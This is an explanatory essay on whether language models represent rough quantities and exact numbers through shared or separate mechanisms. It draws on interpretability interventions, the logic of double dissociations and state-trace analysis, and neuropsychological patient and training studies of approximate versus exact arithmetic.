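# Coarse judgements and exact numbers in neural models

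## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the neural networks behind chat systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer questions about a quantity at different levels of precision. If a user asks whether the first crewed Moon landing came before or after 1975, a model can answer "before". If the user asks for the year, it can answer "1969". "Before" is a coarse judgement, an answer that needs only rough information about a quantity, such as whether it is more or less than another, or near to it or far from it. "1969" is an exact output, an answer that states a specific number, such as a year, sum or count.

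Both answers concern the same fact. The model might retrieve the year once and use it for both questions, or it might hold the coarse answer in one part of its computation and work out the exact number in another. In the second case, changing one part could alter one answer without affecting the other. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, can make such changes and observe the results.

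### Why there might be two mechanisms

A model can place the Moon landing before 1975 without having stored its date. It can rely on learned associations with the Cold War, black-and-white television pictures and President Nixon, which all point to roughly the right period. These associations don't determine the last digit of the year, so to give that digit the model needs a stored link between the event and "1969". Similarly, the tens digits are enough to tell that 36 + 59 is above 50, but getting 95 also requires the units and the carry. Rough dates are useful throughout ordinary text because they affect the vocabulary and which people and objects are likely to appear, while exact years matter in fewer places. Training could therefore plausibly produce one mechanism that supplies a rough date almost everywhere and another that supplies the digits when they are needed.

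Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also makes a decent argument for sharing, in one of the reviews collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If many circuits (sets of model components and connections that together produce a behaviour) write and read a concept, it is efficient for all of them to use one consistent format, much as good code has clear interfaces. Nanda adds that a concept may not use the common format if only one circuit writes it and only one reads it. Many circuits can use "around 1970", which favours a common format for the rough date, but perhaps very few ever need the final 9, so that digit may not use the common format.

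A model's answers alone can't show whether it uses separate mechanisms for coarse judgements and exact numbers. A model that gets "before" right and the year wrong could have two mechanisms or a single imprecise number. Suppose it stores one date for the Moon landing, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is three years. Rounded to the nearest year, the stored date comes out as 1969 about 13% of the time, yet it falls before 1975 about 98% of the time, because the coarse question tolerates larger errors. To learn more, researchers have to change the number inside the model and look at both answers.

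### Three hypotheses and a mixed case

A representation of a number is a pattern of internal activity that stands for that number. Under the one-route hypothesis, the model has a single representation of the year, and the same components carry it to both answers. The model would then produce "before" by comparing the exact year to 1975 as a final step.

Under the separate-readouts hypothesis, the model still has a single representation of the year but uses two readouts. A readout is the later computation that turns an internal representation into a particular answer. One readout compares the year with 1975, and the other produces its digits.

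Under the separate-representations hypothesis, some components compute a rough date and others compute the exact year. The model uses the rough date for coarse judgements and the exact year for exact answers, so the two kinds of answer don't depend on a single shared number.

In the mixed case, a coarse estimate supplies part of the exact answer. Any ten consecutive years contain exactly one that ends in 9, so a model that has narrowed the Moon landing to 1964–1973 and separately worked out that the last digit is 9 has enough information to identify 1969.

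Now imagine an experimenter who can reach into the model and edit what it holds:

| Organisation of the model | Edit | Before or after 1975? | Which year? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | None | before | 1969 |
| One route | Replace 1969 with 1981 | after | 1981 |
| Separate readouts | Replace 1969 with 1981 | after | 1981 |
| Separate readouts | Disable the coarse readout | guesswork | 1969 |
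| Separate representations | Put 1981 into the rough date only | after | 1969 |
| Separate representations | Put 1981 into the exact year only | before | 1981 |
| Mixed | Shift the estimate to 1976–1985 | after | 1979 |
| Mixed | Change the last digit from 9 to 1 | before | 1971 |

The one-route and separate-readouts hypotheses predict the same result when the number itself changes, so only an edit further downstream can distinguish them. The difference between them is also one of degree. Because "before" and "1969" are different words, the computation has to split somewhere under either hypothesis, and the hypotheses differ in how much of it happens after the split.

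The mixed case is the easiest to misread. An experimenter who edited only the last digit would see the year change but not the coarse judgement, and might wrongly conclude that the two answers rely on separate representations. A separate edit to the estimate would reveal the mistake, because it changes both answers and makes the year wrong by exactly ten. This is one reason researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs task A but not B and another impairs B but not A.

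A coarse judgement that stays the same after an edit is informative only if the edit was large enough to flip it. Replacing 1969 with 1972 changes the year, but "before" doesn't change under any hypothesis in the table, because 1972 is still before 1975.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and writes its output one token at a time. Gemma4-12B-it, the main model studied in *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026), splits numbers into single digits, so it needs four steps to write 1969, and the first two digits are the same as in 1981. A coarse judgement such as "before" is typically a single token and takes one step, whereas an exact number can depend on information that the model has to keep for several steps.

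At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is a list of 3,840 numbers in Gemma4-12B-it. A stack of layers (48 in that model) updates it in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at one position without looking at the others. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it:

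$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here the vector $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the vector initially encodes little more than the current token's identity. After the final layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next.

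A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers most often examine those in the residual stream. When they claim to have found a representation of a year, they usually mean a direction in the space of these activations, or a small group of directions (a subspace), along which the activations vary with the year.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. To find dates, they might record the residual stream $h$ for thousands of events whose years they know, then fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is close to the right year. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use.

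Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the output moves as expected. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) combined probing with steering. It took directions from probes for the model's numerical predictions, added them while the model generated its answer, and counted a success whenever the model wrote a larger number than it had originally predicted. On 1,000 test items, the success rate reached 0.73 when the edit covered layers 14 to 19, well above a null intervention. That is good evidence that the direction influences exact outputs. But "larger" is a coarse standard, so the result doesn't show whether the direction selects the number's digits or only pushes the number upwards.

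Ablation means removing or neutralising a component or direction to see which behaviours get worse. The experimenter might set an attention head's output to zero, or subtract from the residual stream the part that lies along a unit direction $v$, so that $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. If the model then gets the year wrong but still makes the coarse judgement correctly, the component matters more for the year. However, the chosen direction may only approximate the one the model uses. As Nanda points out for one such method, ablation then removes only a fraction of the concept, and what is left may be enough to answer an easy coarse question.

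Activation patching replaces part of the activation on one input with its value from another input. It is the closest real procedure to the imaginary edits in the table. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between numbers, distinguishes patching from zeroing an activation or adding to it. For each comparison, it also specifies where the edit is made, which prompt receives it and which output is measured. Any of these can change the conclusion.

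Patching can also target a subspace. Juan and colleagues trained a set of 22 directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, so that swapping the coordinates along them would swap the model's answer to a sum or subtraction:

$$h_b' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b)$$

The vector $h_b$ comes from the problem the model is working on, and $h_d$ comes from a donor problem with a different answer. The edit replaces the 22 coordinates in $h_b$ with the donor's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Depending on the type of problem, the model then wrote the donor's complete answer in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, which is a much stricter test than changing a judgement such as "larger". For coarse judgements, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used the same training method on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. It changed the model's judgements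 about which of two lengths was greater by editing subspaces for the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Both exact answers and coarse judgements therefore respond to this kind of intervention, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether the answers share a representation.

A related result from Juan and colleagues shows why the phrase "the same representation" needs a definition. They compared arithmetic problems in text with identical problems in images. Reusing the directions learned on one kind of input for the other recovered only 53.2% of the causal effect, but recovery rose to 91.4% after a rotation and a single rescaling. The numbers had nearly the same arrangement for text and images, but along different directions. A study that compared only the shapes of two such copies could mistake them for one representation.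 For the hypotheses here, the causal test should decide. A coarse judgement and an exact output share a representation if changing it can change both. Two well-matched copies count as separate representations if an experimenter can edit them independently.

### What a word in the activations can reveal

Interpretability researchers often read a model's activations as words to learn what it is computing before it writes anything. The J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues, for example, finds the activation directions that dispose a model to output particular tokens. Suppose an auditor uses such a tool on a model that is about to state the cost of a project, and the tool returns the word "large". If one representation feeds both the word and the figure, the auditor has learned something about the figure. In the mixed case, "large" gives information about the leading digits but not about the rest.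 If the representations are separate, "large" may carry no information about the figure, and the model could still write a small number.

These tools already work less well on numbers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another inside the Claude models and checked whether later answers changed to match. If France is replaced with China, for example, the capital should become Beijing. Countries worked most reliably and number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small integers somewhere the tool does not reach, or may represent them in directions that do not line up with the tokens for the number words. Nanda thinks such a mismatch is likely for numbers with several digits, because many models have no single token for 22 but probably have a direction for it. He also notes that the method finds the variables a model stores but reveals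 little about how the model computes them, so even a correct reading of "large" would not show whether the model uses that variable to compute the final figure.

Juan and colleagues' arithmetic experiments include a number that someone reading the model's activations could miss. They divided their 22 directions into 9 that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on that choice. Then they took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the coordinates along those 13 directions just before the model began to write. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to the other answer's second digit in 77.6% of cases. Reading that activation through the output layer alone would have revealed the 5 but not the information that decides between 52 and 57.

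## What a dissociation can prove

When Juan and colleagues swapped 13 coordinates in a model's activations, the second digit of its answer changed and the first stayed the same. This is close to what neuropsychologists call a single dissociation, in which an injury or intervention impairs performance on one task and leaves another intact. A double dissociation adds a second injury or intervention that impairs the other task and leaves the first intact. Psychologists have long used both patterns to infer that the mind has separate systems for different tasks, but they have also argued about whether the inference is sound. Most of those arguments apply to neural networks too.

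### The inference from patients

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates the reasoning with two memory patients. HM had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits back to an examiner. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, and it easily explained HM's case as damage to something that only long-term memory needs. KF, who had a severe head injury, showed the opposite pattern. He could recall only the first of two digits, yet he scored normally on a test of learning word pairs. That shouldn't happen if everything has to pass through short-term memory, and when the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he called it theoretically impossible. The better explanation of both patients was that information can reach long-term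 memory without passing through the short-term store.

HM's case couldn't have shown this alone, because a single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. In a 1988 book, Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Reading rare words demands more of the same system, so it fails first when damage reduces that system's capacity. Shallice called this a resource artefact, and nobody would take it as evidence that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

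Shallice showed that one version of a double dissociation has the same problem. Suppose task A withstands mild damage and collapses under severe damage, while performance on task B declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95% on A and 70% on B, and a severely injured patient 10% on A and 30% on B. The first patient does better on A than on B and the second does the reverse, but the second is worse at both tasks, and different amounts of damage to a single system can explain all four scores. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients on each task, requiring the first to score higher than the second on A and lower on B. As long as more damage never improves performance, different amounts of damage to a single system can't produce this pattern.

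If "intact" means scoring above some cut-off, a patient could score just above it on one task and just below it on the other, and so count as showing a dissociation with almost no difference between the two scores. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray therefore proposed in *Wanted* (2003) that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks.

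### One noisy number, two answers

The crossover test rules out a single scale of damage, but a small worked example shows that it doesn't rule out a single representation of a number.

Suppose a model has to answer two questions about a quantity whose true value is 46: what is it, and is it below 60? The model holds the quantity as one number, $x$, which equals 46 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the exact output it rounds $x$ to the nearest whole number, so it is right whenever $x$ lies within 0.5 of 46. For the coarse judgement it answers "below" whenever $x$ is less than 60, which leaves room for an upward error of almost 14 and a downward error of any size. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function, the chances of a correct answer are

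$$P(\text{exact}) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right) - 1, \qquad P(\text{below 60}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{14}{\sigma}\right)$$

An experimenter can damage this model in two ways, by adding noise to $x$ or by moving the criterion that the comparison uses:

| State of the model | States "46" | Answers "below 60" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact, σ = 0.2 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Noise raised to σ = 5 | 8.0% | 99.7% |
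| Criterion moved from 60 to 40, σ = 0.2 | 98.8% | 0% |

The extra noise almost completely destroys the exact output but lowers the coarse judgement's score by only 0.3 percentage points. Both answers come from the same $x$, though someone who saw only these scores could easily conclude that the model had lost its store of exact numbers and was relying on a separate representation of rough size. The order of the steps also makes hardly any difference, since a model that first rounds $x$ and then compares the rounded number to 60 still scores 99.7%.

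Noise in the shared number $x$ can't produce the reverse pattern, in which coarse judgements are impaired and exact outputs are spared. Whenever $x$ is close enough to 46 for the exact output to be right, it is also below 60, so the exact score can never exceed the coarse one. An intervention that produces the reverse pattern is therefore more informative than one that does the opposite.

Moving the criterion does produce that pattern. The model still has an accurate $x$ and still outputs "46", but it now compares $x$ with 40 and outputs "above". The errors are systematic and affect only quantities between 40 and 60, so a test that used only 20 and 80 would miss the damage.

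Together the two interventions produce a double dissociation that passes Shallice's crossover test. The noisy model scores higher than the model with the shifted criterion on the coarse judgement (99.7% to 0%) and lower on the exact output (8.0% to 98.8%). This is good evidence that some component serves the comparison but not the exact output. The result fits the separate-readouts hypothesis, which describes how this model works. It fits the separate-representations hypothesis equally well, because a model with a separate number for each question could give the same scores. It fits the one-route hypothesis only if the final comparison counts as part of the shared route.

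The errors are more informative than the scores. If both answers come from a shared $x$, then whenever the noisy model wrongly answers "above", the exact number it would state is 60 or more. If the model instead had two representations with independent noise, most of those wrong judgements would come with an exact number much closer to 46.

### Plaut's simulations

In the worked example, at least the comparison stage is a distinct part. But Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found a double dissociation in a network that had no separate component for either kind of item. He and Shallice had built this small neural network to pronounce written words by way of their meaning. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of 10 units in between. Connections from the letters to the meaning units gave a first approximation of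 a word's meaning. A loop between the meaning units and 10 "clean-up" units then refined it over several steps.

The network learned 40 words, half concrete (such as TART) and half abstract (such as TACT). The concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average, and the abstract words had 4.7. When a random 20% of the connections from the letter units were removed after training, the network read 52.7% of the concrete words but only 25.4% of the abstract ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units reversed the order, with 28.4% of the concrete words correct and 42.7% of the abstract ones. These scores cross over as Shallice required. They also resemble the scores of real patients. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, and CAV read 36% and 55%.

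Every connection in the network took part in reading both kinds of word, but the words differed in how many features they activated. A concrete word activates many features, which the clean-up loop can often use to repair a poor first approximation. An abstract word activates fewer, so reading it depends more on the initial connections. Damage to the initial connections therefore hurts abstract words most, and severe damage to the loop hurts concrete words most, even though neither site is a store of abstract or concrete words.

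Number questions could plausibly work the same way. If a model first computes a rough value and later layers sharpen it, coarse and exact answers may both depend on both stages, but to different degrees. Damage to the later layers would then look like damage to an exact-number system.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts Plaut's results but thinks the disagreement is mostly over the word "module". He finds it unsurprising that damaging the two sites has opposite effects, since they contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This seems right, and it means the simulations don't show that a double dissociation can arise without a difference between the sites. A double dissociation can show that two sites contribute differently, but an experimenter who labels them "concrete" and "abstract", or "coarse" and "exact", is also guessing what each one contributes.

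Bullinaria is also concerned about network size. In a small network, one unit's contribution to an output can exceed the total from all the units, because the others partly cancel it. Removing that unit then causes large and arbitrary changes, including convincing double dissociations. He found many such units in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. In his simulations with Nick Chater, the apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. Even so, he found that general damage to a fully distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity each protected items, but to different degrees as the damage increased.

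Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated Plaut's experiment on a simpler design, with one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the meaning units. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set or the other. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite. Damage among the meaning units hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results from the letter-to-meaning connections as a double dissociation, because neuropsychologists need only one patient of each kind. That is a weak standard, because a few of 100 randomly damaged networks are likely to show the unusual pattern by chance.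 The difference between damaging the two sets of connections is more convincing evidence of a double dissociation.

Damage to a network's training can produce a dissociation, as damage to its connections can. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form the past tense of English verbs. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, it learned to inflect 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions correctly. With all its connections intact but the regular ending often missing from its training examples, it scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions. An undamaged copy scored 100% on both.

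### Criticisms of the inference and replies

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) argues that the inference fails even without any simulation. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the reverse pattern. Yet both people digest the two foods with the same digestive system, apart from small chemical differences. Similarly, two tasks can share everything except one tiny component each, and damage to those components can produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation. The noisy model with its movable criterion is nearly a case of this.

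Chater also describes two tasks that share every component. An injured right hand stops someone from writing on a blackboard but not from picking fruit, because they can pick with the left hand. Injured legs stop them from picking fruit but not from writing, because they can write sitting down. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, so the double dissociation arises only because the person can work around a different injury in each task. A neural network may also work around damage, since later layers sometimes compensate for a component that an experimenter has removed.

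Double dissociations can also mislead an experimenter when a system does have modules. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules of such a system. Shallice himself pointed out that damage to different parts of a continuous map can produce a double dissociation. One patient with a blind spot may see an object 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not one at 15 degrees, and another patient may show the reverse, even though the two places aren't separate systems. If a model arranges numbers along a continuous curve, damage to the parts around 40 and around 80 could produce a double dissociation in the same way.

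Davies replies that nobody should have treated the inference as a proof in the first place. Scientists choose the best available explanation of their evidence, and a double dissociation can favour one explanation without excluding the rest. He expresses this with Bayes' theorem. Let $T_1$ be the theory that a single system performs both tasks, $T_2$ the theory that separate systems do, and $D$ the double dissociation:

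$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

A double dissociation favours separate systems to the extent that it is more likely with them than with a single system. Davies describes an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow that gives an idea of how likely it is with a single system. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged copies of it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. By their strictest standard, 126 of the damaged copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one did the reverse. Two lesions drawn at random would therefore form a double dissociation with probability $2 \times 126 \times 1 / 13{,}720^2$, or about 1.3 in a million.

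By that calculation, a double dissociation is strong support for separate systems only if the experimenter picked the two lesions at random. Someone who looked through all 13,720 and reported the best pair was certain to find one. Juola and Plunkett make a similar point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), where they describe such cases as the tails of a bell curve. An interpretability researcher who screens thousands of attention heads has the same problem, so it matters how many components they tried and how often random ones of the same size do equally well. How often each pattern occurs is also useful evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow's single network produced one pattern over a hundred times as often as the other, whereas damage to a network with two routes might produce the two more evenly.

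Experiments on neural networks have some advantages over studies of patients. HM and KF were different people, and the argument from them assumes that their memories worked the same way before their injuries. An experimenter can make both interventions on copies of the same model and knows exactly where each one was. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, required the two injuries to be in different places, and Davies argues that knowing their locations can strengthen the case for separate systems. But Plaut's lesions were also in different places, so a difference in location doesn't prove that the systems are separate.

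The critics also accept some evidence of this kind. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected behaviour after damage to remain informative about connectionist models with blurred internal boundaries. For numbers, this means stating what a shared representation predicts and looking for an intervention whose effects it can't reproduce.

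### Plotting one task against the other

Bullinaria credits John Dunn and Kim Kirsner with showing in 1988 that a double dissociation doesn't generally justify inferring separate modules. Dunn and Kirsner's 2003 editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, reopened the debate. Their alternative, as Kadlec and van Rooij explain, is to look for a stronger pattern called a reversed association, which is enough to infer that at least two processes underlie the behaviour.

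State-trace analysis is a way to look for that pattern. The experimenter measures performance on both tasks under several conditions and plots one score against the other, with one point per condition. If both scores depend on a single underlying variable, and each only rises or only falls as that variable increases, then all the points lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. This holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, and the curve needn't be straight.

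With the exact output on the horizontal axis and the coarse judgement on the vertical axis, the noisy model produces these points:

| Condition | Exact output | Coarse judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.2 | 98.8% | 100% |
| σ = 5 | 8.0% | 99.7% |
| σ = 10 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
| σ = 20 | 2.0% | 75.8% |
| σ = 0.2, criterion moved to 40 | 98.8% | 0% |

The first four points lie on a single rising curve, although the exact output collapses long before the coarse judgement gets much worse. The apparent single dissociation at σ = 5 is a flat part of that curve. The last point lies off it. From σ = 0.2 to σ = 20, with the criterion at 60, both scores fall. From σ = 20 to the point with the shifted criterion, the exact score rises and the coarse score falls. This combination is a reversed association, which a single variable can't produce because it would make the two scores either always move together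 or always move in opposite directions.

The plot correctly shows two variables here, the precision of $x$ and the position of the criterion, even though the model has only one representation of the number. State-trace analysis is therefore more reliable than an ordinary double dissociation for testing whether one variable is enough, but neither method can distinguish separate readouts from separate representations. Points on a single curve don't prove that there is only one variable, because the interventions might have changed two variables together or barely changed one of them. Scores near 0% or 100% are also hard to interpret, because large internal changes may hardly affect them.

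### Matching the questions first

Before interpreting a dissociation, an experimenter has to know whether the two questions needed the same amount of information. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely numbers takes about 6.6 bits, while judging whether it is above or below 60 takes at most one. Almost any damage that loses information will therefore hurt the exact output first, however the model is organised.

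Equal difficulty before the intervention doesn't solve this. In the worked example the intact model scored 98.8% on one question and 100% on the other, so the two looked well matched, and yet a moderate amount of noise drove them apart by more than 90 percentage points. What needs matching is how much error each question tolerates. One way to do that is to vary the precision and the kind of answer separately:

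| Question about 46 | Error that changes the answer | σ = 0.2 | σ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it below 60? | 14 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Is it 46 or 74? | 14 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Is it below 46.5? | 0.5 | 99.4% | 54.0% |
| Is it 46 or 47? | 0.5 | 99.4% | 54.0% |

To choose between 46 and 74, the model only needs to know whether the quantity is above or below 60. This requires no more information than the coarse judgement, even though the answer is a particular number. All four questions also have two possible answers, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 1% when guessing among a hundred numbers.

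If the model relies on a single noisy number, its scores depend only on the distance to the boundary. An intervention that damages the two fine questions and spares the two rough ones has probably reduced precision. If it instead damages both choices between particular numbers and spares both comparisons, lost precision can't be the reason, and the case for a mechanism that serves only exact outputs is much stronger. However, the model might answer a forced choice such as "46 or 74?" by making a comparison. The experimenter can instead ask an open question and check whether the model gives "46" or "74" the higher probability.

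Tests of language models need some further matching. The exact numbers shouldn't be much rarer in ordinary text than the numbers in the comparisons, because Bullinaria's frequent and rare items show that a difference in familiarity can look like a difference in mechanism. Tokenization matters too. A model that writes digits one at a time separates 46 from 74 at the first digit but 46 from 47 only at the second, so damage to the second step alone would look like a loss of precision. Pairs such as 49 and 50 help distinguish such damage from a real loss of precision, because they differ by only one in size but already differ in the first digit.

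## Evidence from patients, brain imaging and training studies

The distinction between approximate and exact number processing comes largely from studies of people whose brain injuries impaired their arithmetic. The best known is N.A.U., a former salesman who lost the use of much of the rear half of his left hemisphere after a fall in 1986. The neuropsychologist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen met him three years later and published their study in 1991.

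### A patient who could only approximate

N.A.U. answered 3 when Dehaene asked him what 2 + 2 was. He might also say 5, but never 9 or 47, according to the journalist Robert Kunzig in *A Head for Numbers*. He thought that a year had about 350 days and that a dozen eggs meant 6 or 10. *Understanding dissociations in dyscalculia* (Stanescu-Cosson, Pinel and colleagues, 2000) reports that he repeatedly accepted 2 + 2 = 3 as correct but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He could still tell which of two numbers was larger, although he had trouble reading them aloud. He could only guess whether a number was odd or even.

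N.A.U. could still make coarse judgements but had lost exact answers, a single dissociation. Dehaene and Cohen concluded that people have two systems for mental calculation, but a single noisy estimate could explain nearly all his responses. If his estimate of 2 + 2 had a standard deviation of one, he would have no good reason to reject 3, while 9 would be five standard deviations away. Noise could also explain his trouble with odd and even numbers, because an error of one changes an even number to an odd one. The same explanation could apply to an earlier patient, D.R.C., whom Elizabeth Warrington described in 1982. D.R.C. could no longer recall many simple sums but often estimated them correctly, and made errors that were close to the right answer.

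### The triple-code model

Dehaene's own explanation is the triple-code model, which he proposed in 1992. As Cuetos and Miera summarise it, people represent numbers in three codes and use whichever suits the task. A visual code for Arabic numerals supports calculations with multi-digit numbers. A verbal code, made up of number words, supports counting and the memorised addition and multiplication tables. A magnitude code, which represents nearby numbers similarly, supports estimation, comparison and approximate calculation. Dehaene and Cohen placed the magnitude code in the parietal lobes of both hemispheres and the verbal code in the language areas, which are usually on the left. On this account, N.A.U. could have used the magnitude code in his undamaged right hemisphere to approximate.

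Some evidence for a magnitude code had already come from healthy people. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people took over a tenth of a second longer to choose the larger of 6 and 7 than the larger of 1 and 9. This distance effect is easier to explain if people compare two imprecise magnitudes than if they look up the order of two symbols.

The model also predicts that the right hemisphere can compare numbers but not calculate with them. Cohen and Dehaene (1996), in *Cerebral Networks for Number Processing*, tested this on a patient who had lost the rear half of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres. They flashed the digits 5 and 6 on the left side of the visual field, which sends its signals to the right hemisphere. The patient could tell that 5 was smaller than 6 but, as Dehaene (2002) recounts, could not read the digits aloud or add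 them. Kunzig notes that in experiments of this kind the right hemisphere generally can't pick out the answer to a simple sum even when no speech is required, so its inability to speak probably doesn't fully explain the result.

A further prediction is that multiplication should depend on the verbal code, because French schoolchildren used to recite the tables aloud, whereas subtraction should not, because nobody memorises it that way. In 1997 Dehaene and Cohen described two patients who fit this prediction. A retired artist with parietal damage could recite his multiplication tables but could not work out 3 − 1. When asked which number falls between 2 and 4, he said 7, although he had no difficulty saying which day falls between Tuesday and Thursday. A retired schoolteacher with damage deep in the left hemisphere had lost her multiplication tables, along with the alphabet and the Lord's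 Prayer, but could still subtract. However, multiplication and subtraction both have exact answers, so a double dissociation between them doesn't separate exact outputs from coarse judgements. It is relevant to that distinction only if the patients who can't subtract also can't approximate.

### BRI and LEC

In *Approximate quantities and exact number words* (2003), Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues looked for this cluster of deficits in two new patients. BRI, a 45-year-old former secretary, had a progressive dementia that had damaged her language. LEC, a 76-year-old retired midwife, had suffered a haemorrhage in the left parietal lobe. The researchers gave both women the same tests and compared them with 31 healthy people.

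| Task | Healthy people | BRI | LEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication, errors | 4.3% | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Subtraction, errors | 2.2% | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Addition, errors | 1.9% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Naming 1 to 3 dots, extra time per dot | 24 ms | 77 ms | 540 ms |
| Counting larger sets, extra time per dot | 291 ms | 1,196 ms | 838 ms |

BRI was much worse at multiplication than at subtraction, and LEC was somewhat worse at subtraction than at multiplication. But the two patients barely pass Shallice's crossover test, which requires BRI to subtract better than LEC, because BRI made 9 errors in 54 subtractions and LEC made 10. BRI may also have been falling back on an operation she could still do, since in 60% of her wrong multiplications she gave the sum of the two numbers, answering "nine" to 4 × 5.

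Lemer and colleagues then compared exact and approximate addition, offering two possible answers to each problem. For 6 + 7, the exact version offered 13 and 11, and the approximate version offered 12 and 18 and asked which was closer. Healthy people made about the same number of errors on both versions. On problems with large numbers, BRI chose wrongly 32.5% of the time in the exact version and 5% in the approximate one.

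Since the approximate version tolerates larger errors, a single noisy estimate could explain part of this gap. If BRI estimated each sum with normally distributed error and chose the nearer answer, the error would need a standard deviation of about 2.1 for her to get 32.5% of the exact problems wrong. The same noise would make her wrong on about 15% of the approximate problems, three times her actual error rate. This is some evidence that she had a separate way to approximate, but it comes from one patient and a set of only ten sums. BRI was also very slow on the large problems, so her good approximate score may be due to taking more time.

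LEC at first refused to do the approximate version because she thought she couldn't do it. When she did try, she made few errors but took 1.4 seconds longer on average than in the exact version. She explained that she was working out the exact sum and then comparing it with the two choices, so she was deliberately doing what the one-route hypothesis describes. Accuracy can therefore hide a deficit in approximation, because anyone who can calculate exactly can also answer the coarse question if they have enough time.

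LEC couldn't compensate in this way on another test. Two numbers between 11 and 99 appeared one after the other for 0.4 seconds each, and she had to choose the larger. BRI's error rates were normal. LEC made many errors with numerals, and with clouds of dots she did no better than chance, even when one cloud had twice as many dots as the other. Her exact addition was spared, and noise in a number shared by both tasks can't produce that combination.

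Still, the tests differed in more than precision. LEC's sums used single digits and stayed on the screen until she answered, whereas the numbers she compared were larger and soon disappeared. She also showed signs of simultanagnosia, difficulty seeing several objects at once. Lemer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to her failure with dots, but argue that it can't explain her errors with numerals or her slow approximation. They also acknowledge that two patients aren't enough to establish which deficits go together.

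### Training in two languages

Studies of healthy adults avoid some of these difficulties. If people memorise exact sums as words, learning them in one language should help less in another. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues tested this idea on bilinguals, who practised a small set of exact or approximate sums in one of their languages. They then attempted the same sums in their other language, as well as new sums of similar size. Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) described three training experiments of this kind with speakers of Russian and English.

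Participants did worse on exact sums when the language changed or the sums were new. Neither change measurably affected approximate sums, which MIT News reported participants did equally well in both languages. This is hard to explain if people always retrieve the exact sum first and base the approximate answer on it, because changing the language should then have affected both tasks.

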